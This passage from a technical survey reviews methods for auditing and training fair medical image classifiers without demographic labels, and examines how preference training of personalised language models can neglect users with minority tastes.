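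Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that the common summaries of group gaps all have this upward bias. They recommend reporting the variance between groups after subtracting the average squared standard error of the group results. On US income data, the uncorrected calculation suggested clear differences in sensitivity by race and age, but the corrected result was consistent with no difference.

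Chance can't explain an 88-point range in the cardiomegaly study, and Bissoto and colleagues made their significance tests stricter to allow for the number of comparisons. By those tests, the clusters look only moderately more revealing than the recorded groups. Some individual results are still uncertain. Sensitivity was lowest, at an estimated 0.10, in a cluster that featured men with a high body mass index, but the margin of error was also 0.10. That implies the cluster had fewer than about 40 sick patients, of whom the classifier found perhaps four.

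A fairer test forms clusters without the classifier's output and compares them with random groups. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) did this in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*. They measured how much coarse and fine detail each X-ray contains and grouped scans with similar profiles. Their random groups matched the clusters in size and share of sick patients. AUC consistently varied more between the clusters than between the random groups, sometimes nearly twice as much, so image properties alone can reveal real differences in performance.

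Their most striking result is less convincing. In one US collection, the AUC for detecting fluid around the lungs was between 0.82 and 0.86 for groups defined by age, sex or view, but 0.65 for the worst group their method found. That group combined all the clusters with fewer than ten images, so its members may have little in common except being unusual. In a Spanish collection, the classifier did better than average on the group formed in the same way for two of three diseases.

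The method has passed one test in which the correct groups were known in advance. Bissoto and colleagues added bright lines and a fake hospital tag to X-rays, mostly those of sick patients, and trained a classifier on them. Without labels for either mark, the clustering separated all four combinations: lines only, tag only, both and neither. However, the marks were deliberately strong, and real faults are often more subtle.

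Larger gaps between clusters are also weak evidence about known groups. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) clustered CheXpert scans by image alone and found a gap of 81.3 points, compared with 6.3 for recorded groups. The clusters hardly matched those groups, scoring 0.11 on a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. Their own method instead predicts recorded attributes, such as age or view, and uses a small labelled sample to correct the probabilities. Its estimate for CheXpert was 22.5 points, still far above 6.3. On skin images it estimated 10.8 points when the gap between recorded groups was 33.4, so predicting attributes can still produce large errors even when the groups are named in advance.

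### Clusters as substitutes for sex and age

Queiroz, Anjos and Berton (2024), in *Using Backbone Foundation Model for Evaluating Fairness in Chest Radiography*, tried to make clusters that could stand in for demographic groups. They took embeddings from REMEDIS, a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks). They reduced each embedding to two numbers and clustered the results with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in crowded regions and leaves out isolated ones. This produced 15 clusters from 58,662 CheXpert patients and 22 from 30,802 patients in a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection.

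The clustering separated patients well by sex, with one CheXpert cluster 2% female and another 98%, although others were mixed. Separating patients by age was much harder. Only one CheXpert cluster represented patients over 80, and no NIH cluster represented those over 70, probably because older patients were scattered among younger ones. Two NIH clusters did pick out people aged 20 or under, even though the CheXpert images used to train REMEDIS included no children's scans.

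The researchers then drew equal numbers of patients from each cluster to build a smaller, more balanced dataset.

| Collection | Difference between male and female shares, random sample | Difference, sample balanced by cluster |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 9.16 points | 4.72 points |
| NIH | 6.40 points | 0.24 points |

The improvements of 4.44 and 6.16 points, which they describe as gains in fairness between the sexes, measure only the balance of women and men in the sample. The experiment did not test whether a disease classifier worked equally well for both. The age balance improved only slightly in the NIH sample. DBSCAN also left 14,785 CheXpert patients, a quarter of the total, outside every cluster, so an audit that ignored them could miss the patients with the most unusual scans.

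A gap between demographic groups looks smaller when it is measured between clusters that mix those groups, just as it does when groups are guessed with random errors. If sensitivity depends only on sex, a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 19 points between clusters that are 2% and 98% female, but only 4 points between clusters that are 40% and 60% female. Clusters from REMEDIS could therefore help find a gap between the sexes, but the experiment did not test whether they could do the same for race.

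### Putting a cluster into words

Grouping scans into a cluster doesn't show what they have in common. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) automates that step by using radiology reports and recorded scan details as well as images. The method combines embeddings of all three and runs Domino with the true diagnoses included. It then looks for words that are more distinctive of reports in the error cluster than of reports for correctly classified patients with the same diagnosis. Finally, a model that compares text with images checks whether each word fits the scans in the error cluster better than it fits the other scans.

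To test the method, the researchers planted three faults in classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR. In the first, support devices were misleadingly common among healthy patients. In the second, the training data included very few side views of enlarged hearts. In the third, 30% of abnormal frontal scans were given the wrong label. The table shows the share of the ten top-ranked scans in the best cluster that had the planted feature, averaged over 100 runs.

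| Information used | Misleading devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Images and scan details | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Reports and scan details | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Scan details only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Images, reports and scan details | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| All misclassified scans, without clusters | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Adding more information did not always help. Scan details did best on rare side views because they record the view. With wrong labels, only about half of the combinations beat the simple list of errors. The explanations were more consistent. The method picked out "tube" and "line" for the first fault, "lateral" for the second and "portable" for the third, since portable machines usually take frontal scans.

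Other methods also use language. *LADDER* (2024) reports that its clusters of medical images, including mammograms, are 50% more precise than those of earlier methods. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) shows a vision-language model a collage from each cluster and asks for a five-word description.

A plausible description can still be wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computing students clusters of everyday photographs and asked what kind of photograph the model handled badly. The researchers then tested each answer on a new sample, counting it as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower on matching photographs. Answers were correct 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with another method and 35% with randomly chosen errors. For most clusters, at least one of three students gave a different description from the others.

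Answers that fitted nearly every photograph in a cluster were no more likely to be correct than answers that fitted fewer. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms select only the errors within a group. A cluster of missed diagnoses in overweight men, for example, would not prove that the classifier does badly on overweight men in general. An auditor would have to check the classifier's results for other overweight men too.

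### What a cluster means for justice

A gap in performance between types of image can be a serious safety fault without being discrimination. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of sick patients on one type of scan and 65% on another. If each type makes up half the scans of sick patients in both group A and group B, the classifier detects 80% of sick patients in each group. The hospital should still fix the fault, and can act on it without group labels. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients in badly served clusters to a specialist for review.

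The same fault becomes unfair when one group gets more of the worse scans. If 20% of A's scans and 80% of B's are of the second type, sensitivity is 0.89 for A and 0.71 for B. The classifier treats scans of the same type alike, but it misses a much larger share of the people with the disease in B.

Olesen and colleagues used clustering to investigate an unexplained gap between women and men in the performance of classifiers for collapsed lungs. The clusters led them to chest drains. In CheXpert, drains appeared in 23% of scans of men without a collapsed lung and 15% of scans of women without one. When the researchers made drains equally common in both sexes in the test data, the difference in AUC was no longer significant. That doesn't prove the difference disappeared, and non-experts supplied many of the drain labels, but the result gives developers a specific fault to correct. The researchers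 needed to know each patient's sex to connect the fault to the gap.

Clustering can also miss a demographic gap. The 1,000 sick patients in the running example could be divided into ten clusters, each with 50 people from A and 50 from B. If the classifier finds 45 of the A patients and 35 of the B patients in every cluster, its sensitivity is 0.80 in all ten. An auditor comparing clusters would find no gap, although sensitivity is 20 percentage points lower for B than for A in each of them.

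Something similar may have happened in the cardiomegaly study. Sensitivity was 17 points higher for Black patients than for White patients, while specificity was 5 points lower. This difference was visible only because the dataset recorded race. Neither group was markedly over-represented in any of the 15 clusters, and the only racial or ethnic category that stood out was Pacific Islanders, in one cluster.

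## Training image classifiers without demographic labels

Researchers have also looked for ways to train fairer classifiers without records of patients' groups, since finding a badly served group does not in itself improve its diagnoses. The main methods all start with images and their diagnoses, and a clinic can use the finished classifier without knowing a patient's group. The methods differ in what they use instead of group labels during training.

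| Approach | Extra information needed | What training does differently |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed groups | Group labels for a small sample | Limits the gap between guessed groups |
| No groups | None, or group labels for a small validation set | Gives more weight to cases the classifier gets wrong |
| Discovered groups | Embeddings of the training images | Lowers the error in the worst-served cluster |

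### Using only the confident guesses

A fairness constraint is a limit on the gap between groups that training has to respect while it reduces the average error. Developers without group labels can apply the constraint to guessed groups. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, found that this narrows the true gap, but generally with a worse trade-off between fairness and accuracy than true labels give. They got better results by using only the guesses that the attribute classifier was confident about:

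1. Train an attribute classifier on the people whose group is known, 20% of each dataset in the main experiments.
2. Run it several times on each of the others, switching off random parts of the network each time, and average the probabilities.
3. Calculate the uncertainty u = −Σ pₐ ln pₐ, where pₐ is the average probability of group a. With two groups, u is 0 for a certain guess and 0.69 for a coin flip.
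4. Keep only the people for whom u is at most some threshold H. Train the final classifier on them by minimising the average loss, subject to a limit on the gap between the guessed groups.

On a dataset of US incomes, the best threshold was 0.30, which keeps only people whose more likely group has a probability of at least about 91%. On COMPAS, a dataset of court records used to predict reoffending, the best threshold was 0.60, which lowers the minimum probability to about 71%.

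The table gives accuracy, followed by the gap in equalised odds (the difference in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates).

| Training | US incomes, by sex | COMPAS, by race | Celebrity photographs, by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.1%, 0.091 | 68.1%, 0.325 | 80.3%, 0.183 |
| Constraint on true groups | 82.9%, 0.017 | 63.4%, 0.041 | 78.2%, 0.017 |
| Constraint on all guesses | 82.9%, 0.019 | 63.4%, 0.080 | 80.0%, 0.036 |
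| Constraint on confident guesses | 83.0%, 0.018 | 67.6%, 0.074 | 79.3%, 0.007 |

Confident guesses clearly beat true labels on the photographs, making the classifier both fairer and more accurate. The two performed about equally on incomes. On COMPAS, confident guesses preserved 4 more points of accuracy but left a larger fairness gap. When Kenfack and colleagues varied the strength of the fairness constraint, confident guesses gave the better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on most of their five datasets, none of which was medical.

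Kenfack and colleagues suggest why guessed group labels can sometimes work better than true ones. If an attribute classifier can't tell which group someone belongs to, they argue, the final classifier can hardly discriminate against that person. A fairness constraint that uses true labels still covers these people, which may reduce accuracy without improving fairness much. As evidence, they trained classifiers on the income data without any constraint, using only people whose group was hard to guess. The gap in demographic parity fell from 0.08 to 0.009, and accuracy fell from 82% to 77%. Comparisons between datasets fit the explanation less well, since groups were harder to guess in COMPAS than in the income data, yet COMPAS had the larger gap.

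The explanation also covers only unfairness that depends on recognising the group. Suppose that, in the running example, 100 of the 150 missed patients in group B had blurred scans, which made their group hard to guess. If training dropped these 100 and kept everyone else, sensitivity would appear to be 350/400 = 87.5% in B and 90% in A. The constraint would then correct for a gap of 2.5 percentage points instead of the true gap of 20.

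Using only confident guesses about people's groups can exclude those the fairness constraint should protect. Attribute classifiers are usually less sure about members of under-represented groups, and Kenfack and colleagues found that a stricter confidence threshold can widen the gap in how many people remain from each group. Enough members of the smaller groups remained in their data, but they warn that this needs checking. Their experiments used only two groups at a time, so they don't show what happens to people of mixed heritage, whose group may be uncertain however good the attribute classifier is. For medical images, the number of patients excluded would depend on subgroup separability. When the attribute is sex, few patients would be excluded with chest X-rays, but many would be with retinal images, which reveal sex much less clearly.

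### Training for the worst case

A developer can also avoid guessing groups. If every group of concern makes up at least a tenth of the patients, none can have a higher average loss than the tenth of patients with the highest losses. Reducing the average loss of that tenth therefore lowers the maximum possible average loss for every group, whoever belongs to it.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, developed a smoother version of this idea. They consider every way of reweighting the data within a certain distance of the original and minimise the highest average loss that any of these produces. The smaller the smallest group might be, the larger the distance has to be. In practice, this amounts to picking a cut-off η and minimising the average of

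max(0, ℓ − η)²,

where ℓ is the loss for one person. With η = 0.5, people with losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5 contribute 0, 0.04 and 1. Training ignores the first person and concentrates on the last.

The ceiling can be too high to be useful. In the running example, the classifier misses 200 of 1,000 sick patients. The worst-served tenth would be 100 of those missed patients, so the ceiling is a 100% miss rate.

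Hashimoto and colleagues addressed services that lose the users they serve badly, then retrain on data from those who stay. They tested their method on a program that predicts the next word of a tweet, with crowd workers retyping tweets in either African American or standard American English. When African American English was the minority dialect, median satisfaction among those retyping it rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the program rose from 70% to 85%. These workers did not necessarily speak the dialect. Hashimoto and colleagues call the method unsuitable for high-stakes uses such as lending and criminal justice because the people for whom the model's loss is highest may not belong to the groups known to suffer discrimination, a reason that also applies to diagnosis.

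### Weighting regions of errors

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, direct the extra weight towards types of case instead of individual ones. A learner h predicts the outcome y from the input x, while an adversary f looks for combinations of input and outcome on which the learner does badly. The two train in turn on

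min over h of max over f of Σ λ(xᵢ, yᵢ) · ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), with λ(xᵢ, yᵢ) = 1 + n · f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ f(xⱼ, yⱼ).

Here n is the number of examples and f lies between 0 and 1, so every example keeps a weight of at least 1. The researchers used a simple linear adversary, which has to raise the weight of a whole region of the data rather than of one unusual person. A neglected group benefits if many of its members are in that region.

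The method needs no group labels, even to choose its settings. The table gives the AUC for the worst-served group, with worst-case training tuned to maximise overall AUC.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Worst-case training | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| US incomes | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Law students | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

Adversarial reweighting helped on the first two datasets and did slightly worse than ordinary training on the third, COMPAS. That fits the theory, since a linear model could predict race with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.94 on the first two but only 0.61 on COMPAS. The gains were small, and the experiments did not include images.

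### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simpler method. The developer first trains an ordinary classifier for a limited time and lists the training examples that it gets wrong. The time limit matters because a network that trains for too long may memorise every example, leaving the list empty. The developer then trains a new classifier that minimises

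λ · Σ (loss on the listed examples) + Σ (loss on all the others),

usually by showing each listed example λ times as often.

If the first classifier made the same mistakes in training as in the running example, the list would contain 50 sick patients from group A and 150 from group B. With λ = 5, group A's total weight would be 450 + 5 × 50 = 700 and group B's would be 350 + 5 × 150 = 1,100. Group B's share of the total weight would rise from 50% to 61% without anyone identifying its members.

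Liu and colleagues tested the method on two image and two text datasets, none of them medical. In one image dataset, most photographs of waterbirds had water in the background, so ordinary classifiers did badly on waterbirds photographed on land. Across the four datasets, the method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and a method that used the true group of every training example.

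Liu and colleagues still found group labels essential for a small validation set, which they used to choose the length of the first training run and the value of λ. A hospital without these labels could use worst-class accuracy instead, with the limits described earlier.

### When the hard cases have the wrong label

These three methods share a fault, because a high loss can mean either that the classifier has neglected a type of patient or that the recorded diagnosis is wrong. The software that extracted diagnoses from radiologists' reports for CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, for example, makes mistakes. Some scans are also hard because the disease barely shows, and giving them extra weight can't add information that is missing from the image.

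Lahoti and colleagues demonstrated the problem by randomly changing some of the outcome labels in the income data. Both their method and worst-case training did worse as the share of wrong labels grew. They had set worst-case training to protect any group that made up at least 20% of the data, and its results dropped sharply once more than 20% of the labels were wrong. At that point, wrongly labelled people could make up the entire group that the method was set to protect.

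A simple adversary offers some protection against random labelling mistakes, because they are scattered across the data. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. In the earlier example, doctors missed the disease in a quarter of group B's 500 sick patients, so the training data list 125 of them as healthy. If all 500 scans show unmistakable signs of disease and the first classifier in Just Train Twice correctly flags every one, the method treats its correct answers for those 125 patients as errors. With λ = 5, these patients get a total weight of 625, compared with 375 for the patients whose labels are right.

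If the scans reveal the group, the second classifier learns to give a B patient with clear signs of disease a 375/1,000 = 37.5% chance of being ill. Ordinary training would have given 75%, so the attempted correction harms group B more than the original labels did. Adversarial reweighting could cause the same error, because its adversary is trained to find regions like this one, where scans look like group B's and show disease but are labelled "healthy".

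Wrong labels can also do harm after training. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of breast density on mammograms, warns against using biased labels to set a classifier's threshold. Doing so could substantially affect one or all groups if the wrongly labelled group is a large majority or if the images don't reveal who belongs to it. A hospital can reduce the risk by asking radiologists to reread a sample of the high-loss scans before giving such scans more weight. If many of the diagnoses are wrong, the hospital should correct them first.

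### Separating the lesion from the skin

In dermatology, developers know roughly where some of the demographic information is. Skin tone is visible around a lesion, and a network may use it as a shortcut if one diagnosis is more common among light-skinned patients in the training data. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Achieve Fairness without Demographics for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis*, try to make the network rely on the lesion:

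1. An attention module, a part of the network that learns which areas of an image are useful for diagnosis, produces a map of the lesion. Reversing this map picks out the surrounding skin.
2. A separate program for outlining objects, adapted to skin lesions, provides a second map that sharpens the first.
3. Training pulls the lesion features of patients with the same diagnosis together and pushes those of patients with different diagnoses apart.
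4. It also pulls together the skin features of patients with the same diagnosis, so that differences in their skin matter less.

The objective is

diagnosis loss + Σ α · (L_lesion − L_skin),

with one term in the sum for each layer where the researchers insert the module. L_lesion is low when an image's nearest neighbours have the same diagnosis. It is the average over images of −log(S_same / S_all), where S_all adds up e^(−d²/T) over the other images in the batch, d is the distance between two sets of features, T sets how quickly closeness fades, and S_same counts only images with the same diagnosis. L_skin applies a similar formula within one diagnosis at a time. There, S_same and S_all would always be equal, so Chiu and colleagues altered the formula to make L_skin rise as the skin features move closer together.

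On ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images covering eight diagnoses, the method halved the gap in sensitivity between women and men, summed over the diagnoses. The best of three methods that used patients' sex in training reduced the gap by about a quarter. Overall performance hardly changed for either sex.

The results for skin tone were much weaker, although the design is aimed at skin. On Fitzpatrick-17k, which has 16,577 images and 114 skin conditions, the difference between light and dark skin fell by 10%, compared with 9% for an earlier method that also used no group labels. Dark-skinned patients were already better served in this dataset. Average sensitivity fell from 54.5% to 53.9% for them and rose from 47.8% to 48.3% for light-skinned patients, so about half of the narrowing in sensitivity came from worse results for dark-skinned patients.

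Chiu and colleagues can separate skin from lesion, but skin tone also affects how the lesion itself looks. Redness, for instance, is harder to see on dark skin. A network that ignores the surrounding skin may still do worse on lesions whose appearance was rare in its training data. Their approach would be hard to apply to chest X-rays, where racial information is spread across the image.

### Letting training choose the groups

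Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, train several classifiers and a network that decides which of them handles each person. The people sent to the same classifier form a group, which need not match any demographic one. Let h₀ be a single classifier for everyone, h_k the classifier for group k, and R_k the error rate within that group. Cai and colleagues set two conditions:

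- R_k(h_k) ≤ R_k(h₀), so that the group does at least as well as it would with the single classifier.
- R_k(h_k) ≤ R_k(h_j) for every other group j, so that the group would not do better with another group's classifier.

These closely resemble Suriyakumar and colleagues' conditions for using a patient's disclosed group, except that training now invents the groups. For K groups, the objective is to maximise the average over k of

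[R_k(h₀) − R_k(h_k)] + (1/K) · Σⱼ [R_k(h_j) − R_k(h_k)].

The first part measures the gain over the single classifier, and the second measures the gain over the other groups' classifiers. In practice, Cai and colleagues optimise a smoother substitute. They also penalise uneven group sizes, because training otherwise tended to put most people in one group.

Cai and colleagues tested their method on five datasets about income, reoffending, credit and marketing, but not on medical images. Splitting people into two learned groups raised accuracy by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points over a single classifier, while splitting them by a recorded attribute such as race or sex reduced accuracy on all five datasets. Part of the gain may come from using a more flexible model. The single classifier was a logistic regression, whereas the new system used a neural network to choose between two logistic regressions.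 A single neural network might have improved accuracy as much.

The "fairness without harm" conditions do not guarantee that every demographic group avoids harm. Suppose a learned group contains 100 people from A and 100 from B, and the single classifier is wrong about 20 of each. A new classifier that is wrong about 5 A members and 30 B members makes 35 errors instead of 40, so it satisfies the first condition even though it makes 10 more errors on B.

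### Training on hidden cohorts

In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train on the clusters that auditors use to find badly served patients. A network pretrained on medical images turns each training image into an embedding. A Gaussian mixture model sorts the embeddings into clusters, which they call hidden cohorts. The Bayesian information criterion determines the number of clusters, and each image goes to its most likely one.

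The final classifier minimises

average loss over all images + λ · fairness loss.

If R_k is the average loss in cluster k, the fairness loss can be the highest cluster loss, max R_k, or the difference between the highest and lowest cluster losses, max R_k − min R_k. A developer can also use cluster numbers in place of demographic labels in an existing fairness method. The result is one classifier for all patients.

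Clusters may have a practical advantage over recorded groups because their number does not depend on how many demographic attributes matter. Dividing patients by sex and four age bands produces eight groups, some with very few images, and each additional attribute makes the groups smaller.

The researchers used three public datasets. They grouped 9,948 skin images from HAM10000 by sex, by two or four age bands, and by combinations of sex and age. They grouped Fitzpatrick17K by skin type, and CMMD, a collection of 5,152 mammography images, by age. They trained each of six methods twice, once with the recorded groups and once with clusters, and compared the recorded groups in testing both times. The table gives the averages over all seven ways of grouping patients.

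| Method | AUC gap, trained on recorded groups | AUC gap, trained on clusters | Worst-group AUC, recorded groups | Worst-group AUC, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairDi | 0.0824 | 0.0666 | 0.851 | 0.869 |
| SWAD | 0.0905 | 0.0843 | 0.834 | 0.842 |
| FEBS | 0.0940 | 0.0929 | 0.825 | 0.837 |
| FairCLIP-OT | 0.1012 | 0.0963 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| FIS | 0.1019 | 0.0967 | 0.821 | 0.827 |
| FaMI | 0.0953 | 0.1061 | 0.811 | 0.811 |

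Ordinary training had a gap of 0.1053 and a worst-group AUC of 0.821. FairDi did best. It trains an expert network for each group, then combines what they have learned in a single network. When it used clusters instead of the real labels, its average gap fell by about a fifth and its overall AUC rose slightly, from 0.901 to 0.905, so levelling down does not explain the improvement.

With FaMI, by contrast, clusters increased the gap from 0.0953 to 0.1061, slightly more than with ordinary training. Lost diagnostic information probably isn't the main reason, because FaMI's overall AUC rose from 0.858 to 0.867 with clusters. Some loss is possible, since FaMI is designed to remove information about a patient's group from the embedding and the clusters have very different cancer rates.

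The averages depend heavily on HAM10000, which supplies five of the seven groupings and has a test set of only about 1,000 images. Dividing that set into eight groups by sex and age would leave about 125 images per group on average, so chance could produce a sizeable gap. SWAD's improvement of 0.006 may have little to do with the clusters, because SWAD in its usual form averages a network's weights during training and ignores groups.

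On HAM10000, seven clusters, the number selected by the Bayesian information criterion, gave better results for most groupings than three, five or nine. Embeddings from ResNet18 and MedCLIP gave fairer classifiers than those from CLIP and DINOv2. Adding patients' demographic attributes to the embeddings before clustering made nearly all the results worse.

### The lemma behind the method

Masroor and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why training on clusters should protect demographic groups. Their Lemma 1 assumes that each demographic group G is a union of whole clusters. G's average loss is then a weighted average of its clusters' losses:

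L(G) = Σ (|C_k| / |G|) · R_k ≤ max R_k,

where |C_k| and |G| are the numbers of images in the cluster and in the group, and the sum covers G's clusters. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so reducing the worst cluster's loss lowers the ceiling for every group.

The proof is correct, but its assumption holds only if every cluster contains only women or only men. The researchers' own figures for HAM10000 show that no cluster meets this condition.

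| Cluster | Malignant | Men | Over 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 49% | 21% |
| 1 | 19% | 39% | 30% |
| 2 | 3% | 46% | 26% |
| 3 | 27% | 45% | 45% |
| 4 | 36% | 64% | 65% |
| 5 | 14% | 59% | 44% |
| 6 | 66% | 70% | 76% |

When clusters mix demographic groups, one group's average loss can exceed the worst cluster's. Suppose every cluster has equal numbers of women and men, with an average loss of 0.1 for women and 0.3 for men. Every cluster's average loss is then 0.2, so men's loss is above the supposed ceiling of 0.2. The other version of the fairness loss, the difference between the worst and best clusters, would be zero, so it would not penalise men's higher loss.

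A much weaker guarantee still holds. Losses can't be negative, so a group's average loss is at most the overall average loss divided by the group's share of the patients. In the counterexample, this bound is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for men. For a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, it is ten times the overall average. The bound doesn't require clusters, and ordinary training already minimises the overall average it depends on.

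The case for training on hidden cohorts therefore rests on the experiments, not the lemma. The table does suggest one way it could work. Cluster 6 has the highest cancer rate and the largest share of patients over 60, so better results on its images would help older patients in particular. Training on clusters can narrow a demographic gap when one group has more of the difficult images.

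## Training personalised language models to serve users with rare preferences

Personalised language models can also neglect people who make up a small part of the training data. Here the groups are users with different preferences, such as for brief or detailed answers. A service can detect these preferences without knowing anyone's race or sex, because users reveal them whenever they choose one answer over another.

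### How preference training favours common tastes

In preference training, people pick the answer they prefer from a pair, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that someone prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

where r is the score. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), known as the Bradley-Terry loss. The standard version doesn't take into account who is choosing, so an answer gets the same score for every user.

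Suppose 100 users compare a brief and a detailed answer, and 90 prefer the brief one. If d is the brief answer's score minus the detailed answer's, the average loss is

−0.9 log σ(d) − 0.1 log σ(−d).

This loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.9, which means d = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The reward model has learned the proportions perfectly, but it predicts "brief" for everyone. It is right about all 90 users who like brief answers and wrong about all 10 who like detailed ones, so its accuracy is 90%.

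Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove that a single reward model always amounts to a majority vote of this kind. They also prove that its estimate is further from the minority's true preference than from the majority's, and that its error for the minority grows as the majority gets larger.

The next stage of training can exaggerate the majority's preference. The developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength β for departing from its original behaviour. If the chatbot originally gave brief and detailed answers equally often, this training changes the odds of a brief answer to e^(d/β) = 9^(1/β) to 1. With β = 1, a tenth of its answers would be detailed. With β = 0.5, the odds are 81 to 1, and about 1% of its answers would be detailed.

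Even a large minority may rarely get the answers it prefers. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. By the same formula, with β = 0.1, the chatbot would give direct answers 98% of the time.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how the relative sizes of two groups with opposing tastes affected a single reward model's accuracy for each group, using users simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equally large, the model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was twice as large as the second, accuracy for the second group fell to 49%. When it was ten times as large, accuracy was 42% for the second group and 72% for the first.

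### Why personalisation does not remove the imbalance

A personalised reward model computes a score r(x, h, y), where x is the request, h is information about the user and y is the answer. In principle, it can give the same brief answer a high score for one user and a low score for another.

Li and colleagues' method, P-RLHF, supplies this information as a user embedding that the model receives before the request. The embedding for user i is e₀ + oᵢ, where e₀ is shared by all users and oᵢ is that user's offset. To test the method, the researchers took ten people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and replaced their choices with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. After training, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones, the shortest possible, for the three. User embeddings can therefore capture a minority preference,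 at least when it follows a simple rule and there are many examples from each person.

Rare preferences are harder to learn because there are fewer examples of them. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested three personalised reward models, including one based on P-RLHF, and found that all three did worse for users with unusual preferences. It measures how common a user's preferences are by their support rate, which in one of its datasets is the average share of other users who would make the same choices. In the example, the support rate is 90% (89/99) for a user who likes brief answers and 9% (9/99) for one who likes detailed answers.

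The cause is preference-support imbalance, meaning that the training data contain much more evidence about some tastes than others. If each of the 100 users supplies 20 comparisons, 1,800 of the 2,000 come from people who like brief answers. A user's offset is trained only on that user's comparisons, but the network that turns the offset into a score is trained on everyone's, which include nine times as many examples of the common taste as of the rare one.

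### How PAFO works

Zhao and colleagues wanted a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one group better off and none worse off. Their method, PAFO, trains a separate reward model for each kind of taste and then combines them:

1. Divide the training users into a majority and one or more minorities by their preferences.
2. Train a personalised reward model on everyone. Because common tastes dominate the data, this model serves as the majority's specialist.
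3. Continue training a copy on each minority's comparisons to make a specialist for that minority.
4. Copy a minority specialist to create the final model, called the student.
5. Train the student on everyone's comparisons. For each one, the specialist for that user's group supplies a margin, its score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other, and the student learns to match it. This kind of copying is known as distillation.

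The student minimises

α · (Bradley-Terry loss) + (1 − α) · (cross-entropy between σ(m_T) and σ(m_S)),

where m_T is the specialist's margin, m_S is the student's, and α sets the balance between learning from the user's choice and learning from the specialist. The cross-entropy term pushes the student's margin up in proportion to σ(m_T) − σ(m_S). If the specialist is 88% sure that a user prefers the detailed answer and the student only 27% sure, the push is 0.61. If the student is already 85% sure, it is 0.03. Training therefore concentrates on cases where the student lags behind the specialist.

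Once trained, the student model needs only the user's embedding and some of their earlier choices, so the company running the service doesn't have to know which preference group anyone belongs to.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that these updates approximate a direction that improves every group's results, but they assume that the specialist is always at least as confident in the user's preferred answer as the student is. This can't be true of every comparison, because the finished student predicted the majority's choices in the test data more accurately than the majority's specialist did, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

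### What PAFO achieved

All the users in the experiments were simulated. On Personal-LLM, each of 100 users scored answers with a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, and the 15 users with the lowest support rates formed the minority. On DSP, each of 500 users preferred one of five styles. The common styles were academic (60% of users) and business (25%), while 5% of users preferred each of the entertainment, literary and plain styles.

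The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Variational Preference Learning | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| Group Preference Optimization | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
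| Penalty for uneven results | 71.3 | 90.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 |
| Extra weight for the minority | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

Personalisation does not always help people with minority preferences, so Gârbacea is too optimistic in arguing that it is itself a Pareto improvement that helps them at no cost to the majority. On Personal-LLM, two of the personalised methods, Variational Preference Learning and Group Preference Optimization, predicted the minority's choices less well than a single reward model for everyone. P-RLHF did much better for the minority on both datasets.

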